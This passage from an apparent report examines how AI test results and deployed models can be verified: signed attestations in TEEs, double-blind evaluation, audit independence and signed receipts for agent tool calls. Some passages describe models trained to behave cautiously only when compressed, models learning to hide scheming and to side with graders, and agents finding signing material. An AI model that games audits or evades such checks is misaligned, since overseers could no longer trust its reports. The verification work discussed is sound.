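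A hardware security module makes a key hard to copy but doesn't prevent its misuse. An intruder who controls a connected computer can use the module to sign a false result, much as DigiNotar's intruder used the company's own systems to issue certificates. The laboratory should therefore have a person approve each signature, or at least check afterwards that every signature matches a real test. It should also keep its keys away from the systems it tests, since AI agents found signing material in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

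Revoking a stolen key stops its use, but only after somebody notices the theft. A forged TEE.fail attestation showed no sign that the key was stolen, and Intel gave the machine an excellent status. With a public log, a laboratory could spot results forged in its name. Attestations are harder to monitor because a busy server may produce thousands and its owner may not keep a list of them. Someone checking the log could still notice if one chip appeared to be running two different systems at once.

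An owner who suspects that a thief has copied an Intel machine's key can reset the machine, which gives it a new identity. Verifiers that accept only the new identity will then reject the thief's statements. But the thief may keep presenting the old identity with the old statement of ownership. Bronk and colleagues' format has no built-in way to withdraw such a statement, and Intel's tool makes it valid for five years by default. They recommend shorter periods, and a few weeks would suit a live status scheme much better.

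### Results signed before a theft

Revoking a key can also destroy honest evidence. Suppose a laboratory signs the 2.4% result for Assistant A on 1 March. A thief copies the key on 5 March, and the laboratory finds out on 9 March. The thief can sign a result of 0.4% and backdate it to 1 March. A reader who has only the two signed files can't tell which is real, so every result the laboratory signed with that key becomes worthless as evidence.

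An append-only log solves most of this problem. If the 2.4% result was in a checkpoint that witnesses countersigned on 1 March, it must have existed before the theft. The thief's result can enter the log only after 5 March, whatever date it carries. Readers can keep everything logged before the theft and discard what was logged later. The laboratory can then re-sign its honest results from the last few days with a new key.

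If nobody knows when a key was stolen, the cut-off for trusting its signatures has to be the last time the key was certainly safe. For a chip in a data centre, that might be the day it left the factory. Using a new key each day makes the problem much smaller. Readers can then require that each result enter the log on the day its key was valid, so a single stolen key casts doubt on at most one day of results.

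### Checking without trusted chips

All these remedies still require the reader to trust somebody's chip. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that rival governments would never agree on one. For three decades, researchers in nuclear arms control tried to build electronics that both sides could trust, and they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, therefore proposes a system in which each side trusts only its own:

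1. Simple devices called taps hash all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers over their outside connection. The hashes go to the other side, called the verifier, while the traffic itself stays in the data centre.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must put the matching traffic into a group of computers in the data centre that have no outside connection except a few controlled links.
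3. Some of these computers belong to the operator and some to the verifier. Each side's computers check the traffic against the hashes, run the AI model again to see whether it gives the same output, and look for breaches of the agreed rules.
4. If both sides' computers agree, a short result leaves the room. If they disagree, an investigation begins.

The operator gets a copy of everything the verifier's devices send and recomputes it, so those devices can't easily be used to smuggle out secrets. Both sides must trust only simple parts, such as glass fibre splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which inspectors from both sides can examine. To forge attestations, a thief who stole a tap's signing key would also have to block the real tap's output unnoticed and supply plausible traffic in its place.

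Random checks are enough because a single detection can expose a government that is cheating on a treaty and wants to stay hidden. Suppose the operator secretly sends 1% of requests to an unapproved model. If the verifier checks 300 random requests, and each check is reliable, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the operator cheats on only one request in 10,000, reaching the same chance takes about 30,000 checks. Random checks are therefore much better at finding widespread cheating than changes aimed at a few people.

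The proposal relies on a closely watched building instead of a trusted chip. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps, any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers, and the outside perimeter. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the simple parts and sensors, and confirm who made each device. Even after inspection, neither side would trust a chip that it had not made domestically. The servers must also be able to communicate with the outside only through the taps, which may be the hardest condition to guarantee.

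Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These figures are targets, since nobody has built the whole system. The cost would include guards, inspections and storage as well as the taps and extra computers. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months, using parts already on sale.

The paper is a working draft and leaves large questions open. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and the two sides would need an agreed way to find out which. Much of the traffic in a data centre has nothing to do with AI requests, and Cankaya asks engineers how much of it a second computer could reproduce. The draft also doesn't cover how to install the system securely.

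Guards and inspectors from two rival countries would be excessive for a consumer assistant, but its operator and an outside auditor could use a smaller version of the scheme. The hashes would go into a public log, and the auditor would check a sample each day. The log would lock in the evidence within moments, but it would take hours to confirm that version 7 had answered. The auditor's programs could also count harmful answers in real conversations without the conversations leaving the building. This would require the operator to keep those conversations or be able to reproduce them, whereas Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to delete them.

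## Signed test results from named evaluators

*Attestable Audits*, by four computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, proposes running safety tests inside a TEE. The design lets the auditor keep its questions secret and the company keep its weights secret. Users can later check that the model they are talking to is the one that received the score.

### From the test to the user

At each step of the design, a TEE starts from a published software image, creates a new key pair, and attests to the image and the public key together. The parties check this attestation before they encrypt anything to the key.

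1. To prepare the model, the company sends its weights, *M*, to the TEE, which makes a compressed copy, *Q*. The TEE publishes an attestation containing the hashes of both, so anyone can see that *Q* came from *M*. A company can skip this step if the full model fits in the TEE that will run the test.
2. To run the audit, the company sends *Q*, and the auditor sends the test program and the questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the system, and produces one overall result, *R*. An attestation in a public log then links *R* to the hash of *Q* and the hash of the test.
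3. To answer users, a new TEE downloads these attestations from the log and includes them in its own. The company loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash differs from the one in the attestations. Each reply comes with a further attestation, which covers the hash of the model, the prompt, the reply and *R*.

If Assistant A ran this way, a user's software would check the attestation, look up the model's hash in the log and find the audit with the 2.4% result. A match would mean that the auditor had tested the same weights that answered the user. If the operator loaded version 8 but kept quoting version 7's score, the software would detect the mismatch.

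A user could also keep a signed reply and show it to a regulator as evidence of a harmful answer that the audit had missed. The Cambridge researchers imagine the operator of a self-driving car proving in court that the model driving at the time of an accident was the audited one. The hash check would also detect when an engineer had deployed the wrong version by mistake.

The design needs some repairs before anyone relies on it. The researchers write that the audit attestation binds the result, but their pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the test to the signing function and publishes *R* separately. In a system built that way, an operator could change a published result from 2.4% to 0.4% and the signature would still be valid. Adding *R* to the signed fields would fix this. The researchers also leave out attacks that block messages, so whoever runs the machine could cut its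 connection after a bad result and try again later. Announcing each test in the log beforehand would expose these retries.

### What the test costs

The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, using ordinary processors. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta publishes, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), news articles to summarise (XSum), and messages from real users, a few of which try to get round a model's safeguards (ToxicChat). For comparison, the researchers ran the same compressed model on a server without a TEE, and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

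| | TEE, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 4 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE slowed the model by only about 10% but roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU. The researchers say the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary server ($2.61 against $0.12). At their own prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

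The cost is still small. If Assistant A were a model of this size and gave 1,000 answers of 256 tokens, the longest that the toxicity test allowed, the test would cost about $15 in the TEE and 31 cents on the GPU. Time is a bigger problem. One TEE would need about 39 hours, so the test would have to start more than a day and a half before its result was published, unless the auditor split the questions among many machines.

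GPUs with built-in TEE features have since removed most of this difference. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, put the usual overhead of NVIDIA's version at 5% to 7%. Their company, Tinfoil, sells such services, so it has an interest in a low figure. They also report one case where the overhead was 33% to 38%. In that case, Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used Tinfoil's system to run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs while a research tool copied out the model's internal activity.

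The overhead arises because the TEE encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU. Normally the software records the hundreds of GPU operations needed for one token, then replays them with a single command. The research tool can't read a replay, so the processor has to send each command separately, and each one is encrypted. McCann-Sayles and Verma reported that the overhead was still 33% with the recording switched off and the tool removed, so the tool itself added little. They suggest switching the recording off only for the parts of the model that the auditor wants to examine. An auditor who needed only the answers could keep it on.

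### When the tested model is a compressed copy

A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The prototype's TEE was short of memory, so the researchers had to test the compressed version. They suggest that a company could deploy the full model and cite the compressed model's audit as a valid approximation.

The attestation from the preparation step proves where the compressed copy came from, but not that it behaves like the original. The prototype's results are only partly reassuring on that point. The model scored 51.4% on MMLU in compressed form and 58.9% on the GPU, but some of that gap came from replies that the scoring program could not read. Without those replies, the compressed model scored 57.4%. Compression seemed to affect toxicity less. The researchers counted 10 toxic answers in 500 from a 2-bit version, 12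 from the 4-bit version and 11 from an 8-bit version, differences that could easily be chance.

Even if two versions each fail on about 12 prompts, the prompts may differ. Deliberate differences are more worrying. A developer who knew the compression method might train a model to become cautious only once compressed, and every hash and signature would still be valid. For Assistant A, the log should record that the 2.4% result came from a compressed copy of version 7. Better still, the auditor could test the full model, which GPUs with TEE features now allow.

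The same problem arises with filters and hidden instructions. In the toxicity test, the model's only standing instruction was to be helpful and respond to the message. A score from such a test would not describe a public assistant unless the operator also loaded the rest of the assistant's configuration into the TEE.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four other organisations announced that they had used a TEE to test a commercial model whose owner could not see the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first such test of a proprietary model in the frontier class. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest and fastest of its family, which had been on general release for about a year.

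An evaluator that tests a model through its owner's ordinary interface has to send the owner the test questions. A contract can forbid the owner from keeping the questions, but they may still end up in training data by accident, and a model trained on them will score too high. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but companies rarely share the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

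For the pilot, Google supplied the weights, the code that runs the model, and the cloud servers. MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the outputs and graded them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test for harmful content in Singapore's context, using its own secret prompts. OpenMined, also a nonprofit, wrote PySyft, the software that coordinated the process. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and that neither evaluator could see the weights.

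PySyft's procedure works as follows:

1. One party starts a TEE that includes a GPU. It can switch the TEE off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party asks the TEE for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practise on.
4. Each party uploads its code and its secrets, and may black out parts of the code.
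5. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
6. Once both have approved, the TEE runs the test and sends the result to whichever parties they agreed on.

The difficult part is the blacked-out code, which might copy the questions and send them out. OpenMined's solution relies on the fact that even secret code consists of small, well-known operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. A program checks that the hidden parts call only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't leak the questions, even though they don't know exactly what it does.

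The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source operations was too big a job, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the list, but agreed to go ahead. Google publishes the source of the operating system inside the TEE, but outsiders can't rebuild it exactly because each build includes Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google at several points where the method should have made trust unnecessary. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to improve it.

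They found that computing was no longer the main obstacle. They cite NVIDIA's 2023 tests, which showed an overhead of less than 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review took far more effort. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. The 2026 pilot went considerably further by protecting secrets that both sides cared about.

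Trask and colleagues also speculate that the method could contain highly capable models, because a model that altered its own weights or sandbox would no longer match the attested hash and the machine would stop at once. This would require continued checks after the software had loaded.

### The tested copy and the public service

Google's service signed the attestation, which identified the software the TEE had loaded. No one published a signed score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report containing qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The technical report describes the test but gives no score and doesn't mention AVERI signing one.

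It also describes no way of confirming that the tested copy was the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that customers use. Google sent the weights into the TEE when the TEE started, and AVERI had no published digest to compare them with. There is no reason to suspect that Google substituted a different model, since it had little to gain in a test whose results stayed private. A company would have more to gain if the score were published on its status page. McCann-Sayles and Verma say their system lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights, but this is true only if someone has established which weights the public gets.

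Like the tests in system cards, outside tests may use a different configuration from the public service. When Anthropic tested several OpenAI models in 2025, it used the developer interface, with some safety filters relaxed so that the tests could run. Anthropic warned that many of its findings would therefore not apply to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. OpenAI tested Anthropic's models under similar conditions.

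Google could close the gap with the last step of the Cambridge design. It would log a digest of the weights, instructions and filters, set the TEE to run only what matches that digest during the test, and serve the public from TEEs that attest to the same digest. The pilot shows that the testing is practical for a commercial model, and Apple already serves users from attested machines, so the serving is practical too. Nobody has yet combined the two for a public assistant.

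A test result should identify the test as precisely as it identifies the model. Trask and colleagues give the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one passage and 1.4 in another, where they describe its criteria for harmful answers, though they may be referring to separate parts of the benchmark. A hash of the prompts and grading rules would have identified the test exactly without revealing any questions.

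### What a measurer's name adds

In the Cambridge design, the hardware signs the result and the auditor doesn't have to, so readers have no one to ask whether the test was good. The prototype used a small language program to decide which answers were toxic, and the attestation would have been just as valid if that program couldn't tell toxic answers from harmless ones.

An evaluator's competence matters most when harm is a matter of judgement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale AI, which developed DualChem with a US government centre, found that the models' ratings of how dangerous a question was differed considerably from the experts'. The models usually answered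 even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. A chemist and a layman could therefore read the same 1,000 answers from Assistant A and report quite different rates of harmful answers, so a reader needs to know which of them signed the result.

Evaluators also differ in how much they can see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit deserves:

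- At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system.
- Level 2 gives them more non-public information and a broader view of the company, and they take less on trust.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A status line could show the level beside the score so that readers don't mistake a quick test for a full investigation. The double-blind pilot protected the questions unusually well, but strong cryptography alone would not have qualified it for a high level, because it covered only one copy of one model and none of the company's wider practices.

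MINT Research reports that Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, wants outside evaluators to examine versions of a model from partway through training, because a model may show signs of scheming at that stage and then learn to hide them. In one test scenario that involved breaking a promise, an earlier version from an OpenAI training run sided with whoever was grading it, against its developer's preferences, 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. A signed test of only the finished model would not reveal such a trend.

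Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. This suits live status claims. If the 2.4% figure applied to one code digest, software could withdraw it as soon as the operator attested to a different one. That would give the operator a reason to get each new version tested promptly.

### Independence and money

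It is hard to judge an evaluator's independence from its name. The double-blind report has 30 authors, and half of them list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, who also belongs to OpenMined. OpenMined names Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta among its early funders, though it credits the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving with supporting the work from its prototypes to the pilot. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. A reader who saw "AVERI" or "OpenMined" beside a score would want to know about these ties. They don't make the work wrong, and a pilot inside Google's cloud could hardly have happened without Google's engineers.

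Brundage said in a public reply, quoted by MINT Research, that AVERI took no payment for the pilot. Its policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts credits to use models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind. The policy is fairly strict even with this exception, since an evaluator needs access to models. It may be hard to extend to a whole industry, because auditors will need salaries. Brundage has suggested that AI companies pay into a common fund, or that a company pay for its audit without choosing the auditor.

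How an auditor is chosen probably matters more than how it is paid. If Assistant A's operator hires a different laboratory each year, a laboratory that reports a harsh result may lose the next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would set standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient one. They would also require a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and auditors. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes AVERI as a think tank that will run pilots and encourage others to do the auditing, rather than fill the market itself.

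Government laboratories could also run the tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme that the US standards agency started in July 2026. Companies submit models to the agency's own closed environment, where they are tested on unseen data. The agency therefore controls both the computers and the questions, unlike the evaluator in the Gemini pilot. The first tasks concern images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the scheme doesn't yet produce anything like a harmful-answer rate. It also tests submitted copies, so it would need the same link between the tested model and the public service.

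Government bodies change their names. In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to do research with OpenMined on confidential testing, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). FedScoop now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A register of measurers would have to link both names to the same body and its keys, or a reader might think an old result came from a different body.

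### Liability and the right to publish

A signature shows who stated a figure, but the signer can still limit its legal liability for that figure. EY let outsiders read its audit of Apple's servers only if they agreed not to rely on it. A laboratory could attach the same condition to the 2.4%, and a user harmed by Assistant A might then have no claim against the laboratory. But a laboratory that could be ruined by any honest mistake would not sign results at all. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, similar to the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. In a live scheme, revocation could take effect within minutes, because readers' software would stop accepting the laboratory's key.

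The right to publish bad results is at least as important. PySyft lets the parties decide who receives a result, and in the Gemini pilot the public received none. That was reasonable for a trial of the method, but the same terms would let an operator release only its best result. Trask and colleagues mention a laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the highest scorer. MINT Research identifies the laboratory as Meta, which ran the tests before releasing Llama 4.

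An evaluator's contract should therefore let it log every completed result, good or bad, without asking the company. Brundage and colleagues would first give companies a chance to correct factual errors, and would let them publish summaries while boards, and sometimes regulators, received the full reports. A single rate of harmful answers contains little to redact. The law is moving slowly in this direction. Illinois audits will begin in 2028 and come with published summaries, and MINT Research notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to giving qualified outside evaluators adequate access and time.

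In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that verification is the most urgent task. Cotra investigates AI risks at METR, an independent evaluator, and argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught the models to game the tests. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones.

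This is right about the larger risks, for which nobody has a test worth signing. A rate of harmful answers is precise enough to verify, though, and a signed log would keep some of the evidence that Cotra wants. But publishing the evidence conflicts with keeping questions secret, since outsiders can't judge a test they aren't allowed to read. An evaluator could ease this conflict by publishing its questions after retiring them. MLCommons holds prompts in reserve so that it can replace used ones. If the evaluator logged a hash of its questions on the day of the test, anyone could later confirm that the published questions were the originals.

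### Tang's three steps

Tang applies the same idea of delayed publication to the model itself. Tang set out the proposal in August 2026, after SpaceXAI asked for help in publishing the recommendation system behind X's "For You" page. Releasing the weights could have helped fraudsters, and would not even have shown which system was running. The proposal has three steps:

1. The operator puts a hash of each deployed version in the model's name, and runs the model so that the same prompt always gives the same reply.
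2. The tests for the system card run inside a TEE, which records the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. The operator deposits a copy of the deployed system with a third party, who releases it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models are more capable in every dangerous respect that the company tracks. Anyone can then check the hash and rerun the tests.

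If OpenAI had followed the first step, a change in the model's name would have shown researchers the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But a dishonest operator could keep displaying the old hash, and nobody without the weights could tell. The TEE in the second step attests only to the test, so it doesn't verify what the public service runs afterwards. The proposal leaves the same gap as the Gemini pilot until the day of release.

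Once the third party releases the model, the evidence becomes strong. Suppose a user logged a prompt and Assistant A's reply in March, and the third party released version 7 two years later. Anyone could then run the old prompt on the released model and compare its reply with the logged one. If the replies differed, either the operator had been running something else or some setting had changed. To rule out a changed setting, the deposit would also have to include the hidden instructions and settings. This check would deter an operator that expected to still be operating in two years, but it could not warn a user in March.

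The release may be the hardest part to enforce. Somebody has to decide when public models have caught up, and the operator will usually prefer to wait, since a model that is no longer dangerous may still contain valuable trade secrets. The depositary could at least confirm on the first day that it held a file with the published hash, which would prevent the operator from inventing the file later. If the operator also served users from attested TEEs, as in the Cambridge design, readers would get live evidence and could later check whether the hardware's attestations had been accurate.

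### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs before release, which let a company prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The operator first publishes *c*, the hash of its weights *w*. For a prompt *p* and a reply *x*, it then produces a proof that it knows some *w* for which H(*w*) = *c* and *f*(*w*, *p*) = *x*, where *f* is the published program that runs the model. A reader's software checks the proof using only *c*, *p* and *x*. The proof relies only on mathematics, so a thief with a stolen Intel key could not forge it.

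In 2025, *Attestable Audits* dismissed such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than its own method. Anthropic's FlashProve prototype gives a more recent figure for similar mathematical proofs.

| Method | Cost compared with ordinary GPU service |
|---|---|
| TEE on ordinary processors (2025 prototype) | About 48 times |
| TEE with GPUs (2026) | 1.05 to 1.07 times |
| TEE with GPUs, reading the model's internal activity (2026) | 1.33 to 1.38 times |
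| Mathematical proof (FlashProve, 2026) | About 72 times |

The figures are only a rough guide because they come from different models and machines, but the gap between a TEE with GPUs and a proof is too large for those differences to explain. Checking a proof for a 1,024-token request also takes 17 seconds with FlashProve, so one computer would need nearly five hours to check 1,000 proofs in turn.

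The proof also can't keep a test secret from the company, which has to run the computation to prove it and therefore sees the questions. It hides the weights from the evaluator, but the whole purpose of the Gemini pilot was to hide the questions from the company. A TEE is therefore better for secret tests, and it needs much less computation.

Proofs look more useful for checking the public service between tests. If an operator proved one reply in every 10,000, this would add less than 1% to its normal computing load. Outsiders would have to choose the replies at random after the operator had sent them, so that the operator could not prepare honest answers just for the replies it expected to prove. Each proof would use the same *c* that the auditor logged with the 2.4% result, and would also have to cover Assistant A's filter and hidden instructions.

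## TRACE and signed receipts from running agents

An AI agent can use tools to look up customers, send email or pay bills. Several projects make agents leave receipts, which are signed records of single actions or decisions, because a signed test result doesn't show what an agent did with its tools on a given day or whether any rules limited it. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) has the most industry support of these projects. It is an open format that ties a list of an agent's tool calls to the rules in force and the hardware that enforced them. OPAQUE, which sells software for confidential computing, introduced TRACE in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, announced that it would take over governance of the format.

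### What a record contains

AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1*, published by the open-source project that maintains the format, gives a sample record for an agent that processes payments. It has twelve fields:

| Field | Content | In the sample |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_profile` | Version of the record format | TRACE v0.1 |
| `iat` | Time of issue | A date in June |
| `subject` | Name of the agent | A payments processor |
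| `model` | Provider, model, version and hash of the weights | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| `runtime` | Type of TEE, code digest and a link for checking it | AMD SEV-SNP |
| `policy` | Hash and version of the rules, and whether they are binding | Version 1.2.0, enforced |
| `data_class` | Sensitivity of the data | Confidential |
| `tool_transcript` | Hash of the list of tool calls, and their number | 3 calls |
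| `build_provenance` | Where the software came from and how its makers built it | Level 2 of SLSA, a supply-chain standard |
| `appraisal` | Verdict on the attestation, and who gave it | "Affirming" |
| `transparency` | Address of the log entry | An entry in AgenTrust's registry |
| `cnf` | Public key for checking the signature | An elliptic-curve key |

The `policy` field is the most useful one for a live status claim. It could support an operation claim such as "payment rules 1.2.0 enforced". But a hash only identifies the rules and doesn't show whether they restrict anything. To find that out, a reader needs to see the rules or rely on someone who has read them.

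The `model` field is weaker evidence. Anthropic doesn't release the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a company that rents the model can't hash them and would have to copy the hash from Anthropic. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026), OPAQUE's chief platform officer, lists what a record covers today: which tools the agent called, the result of applying the rules to each call, and which rules the software had loaded. The list doesn't include the model.

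The sample also contains two contradictory dates, an issue time in June 2025 and a log entry address dated June 2026. This mistake is harmless in a sample, but a signature over contradictory dates would still be valid, so the software that checks real records has to compare them.

### RATS, EAT and SCITT

TRACE mostly combines existing standards. The first is RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set out in *RFC 9334* (2023). RATS separates three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the verdict. If a bank let Assistant A make payments, the attester would be the server that controls the assistant's tool calls, and the bank would be the relying party. The verifier could be a company the bank hires for its ability to read an AMD attestation. The operator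 shouldn't be able to choose a lenient verifier. The bank should also get the verdict under the verifier's own signature, because anyone can write "affirming" in a record.

EAT, the Entity Attestation Token of RFC 9711, is a common format for the evidence. It gives standard names to facts such as the time of issue, so one company's software can read another's records. A project that uses EAT publishes a profile specifying the facts its records must contain, and TRACE is one such profile.

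The third standard, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), covers the log. The IETF published the SCITT architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. If the statement meets the service's admission rules, the service adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed proof of registration. This works much like Certificate Transparency, except that the entries can be signed statements about anything.

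### One tool call from request to verification

AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes the project's own program for producing TRACE records. The program is a gateway that stands between an agent and its tools. It handles calls in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual format in which agents request tools. In AgenTrust's example, an agent asks the sales software Salesforce for its contacts at a customer called Acme Corp. If Assistant A were that agent, the call would go like this:

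1. Before accepting any calls, the gateway hashes its own code, its settings and its rules, and the processor includes the result in an attestation.
2. Assistant A sends its request to the gateway instead of to Salesforce.
3. The gateway compares the request with the rules. It allows the request, blocks it, or blanks out part of it.
4. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a list in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. Salesforce receives the request only if the rules allow it.
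5. At the end of the session, the gateway puts the hash of this list into a TRACE record and signs the record with a key that never leaves the TEE.
6. The record goes into a public registry, which is an append-only log.
7. An auditor runs a separate program that checks the signature, the age of the record and the links in the list, and compares the hash of the rules with the approved one.

In late July, Siddique listed step 6 as work in progress. Without that step, people can check only the records they already have, and the operator can withhold any records it dislikes.

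Step 7 depends on where the auditor gets the public key. The record contains one, but a forger could sign a false record with a new key pair and include the matching public key. The auditor's program must therefore confirm that the hardware attestation covers the key in the record. Trusting the record's own key without this check is an easy mistake to make. Two outsiders reviewed a verifier that 1F916 Maintainer had published for a different kind of agent record, and each found a case in which it checked a signature against a key supplied by the record under test.

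Several settings also determine how much a valid record is worth. In "advisory" mode, the gateway records that a call breaks the rules but still lets it through. In software mode, which developers use on ordinary laptops, the gateway signs its records without hardware attestation. Version 0.2.0, described in *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, switched to software mode automatically when it found no suitable processor. Newer versions are much safer because they won't start without one unless the developer has asked for software mode.

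By default, the gateway signs one record per session, so an agent that worked all day in a single session would have no signed record until the evening. Operators can instead choose a record for every call, which a live status page would need. That option also suits the version of MCP released on 28 July 2026, which dropped sessions from the protocol so that any server can take any request.

Siddique reports that in its first tests on real hardware, the checking program correctly verified an AMD attestation from Microsoft's cloud and an Intel one from Google's. Siddique also acknowledges, citing TEE.fail, that the design assumes an attacker has no physical access to the machine. An operator that owns its servers could therefore forge a TRACE record with the same stolen keys it could use to forge any other attestation.

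### The companies behind TRACE

AMD and Intel make the processors that sign the attestations, and Microsoft rents out machines that contain these processors. Each would gain if customers or regulators started asking for TRACE records. The fifth backer is the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body in Abu Dhabi. It is contributing quantum-resistant cryptography, and TII (2026) says the institute will serve as the reference environment for "sovereign" AI, which a country runs on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose assistants most people would want to check, are not among the backers.

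OPAQUE has the most direct interest. Siddique proposes that anyone should be able to produce the evidence with free software, while companies charge for vouching for it, as certificate authorities do on the web. Siddique acknowledges that a commercial authority would bring back some of the concentration of power that an open format is meant to avoid, and that formats tend to change to suit their largest user. Authorities can also fail, as DigiNotar did. Records that anyone can check against the chip maker's keys offer some protection, because customers could leave a bad authority without changing the format.

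It is less clear who will develop the standard day to day. The Linux Foundation first announced that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later reported that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the group from their statements. The foundation also reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software in ten weeks. The downloads show some interest, but they are a poor measure of the number of users because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

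### When a receipt counts as saved

A gateway that crashes just after allowing a payment may lose the record of it. Beshane built the RuntimeGuard-AI V2 prototype around this problem. For each decision, the prototype returns a signed receipt with a field called "durable". In the fastest mode, it replies as soon as it has handed the record to the operating system, and sets the field to false. In the two slower modes, it waits until the operating system reports that the record is on the disk, and sets the field to true. A reader can then tell whether the record should have survived a power cut.

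Much of the 16-millisecond median in the slower modes is time spent queueing. Each record gets the next number in a single series, so the program saves only one at a time, and each save takes about 4 milliseconds. Beshane's 16-millisecond figure came from four requests in progress at once, each waiting for roughly four saves. With eight requests, the wait is 32 milliseconds. Throughput therefore stays near 250 records a second (1,000 ÷ 4), however many requests arrive together.

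A service with thousands of calls a second would need many separate series, or would have to save records in batches, as databases often do. Batching would add delay, since the first request in a batch has to wait for the last.

Beshane's earlier version of the system came with performance figures that the released software did not reproduce and a cryptographic proof that was unrelated to the AI model. Beshane discarded the proof and measured everything again. The new version stops completely if it can't save a record, because continuing would leave a gap in the record numbering. After a restart, it rejects any history with such a gap. It can't detect actions that bypass it, or the replacement of the whole history with an older copy.

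### A signed record is still a self-report

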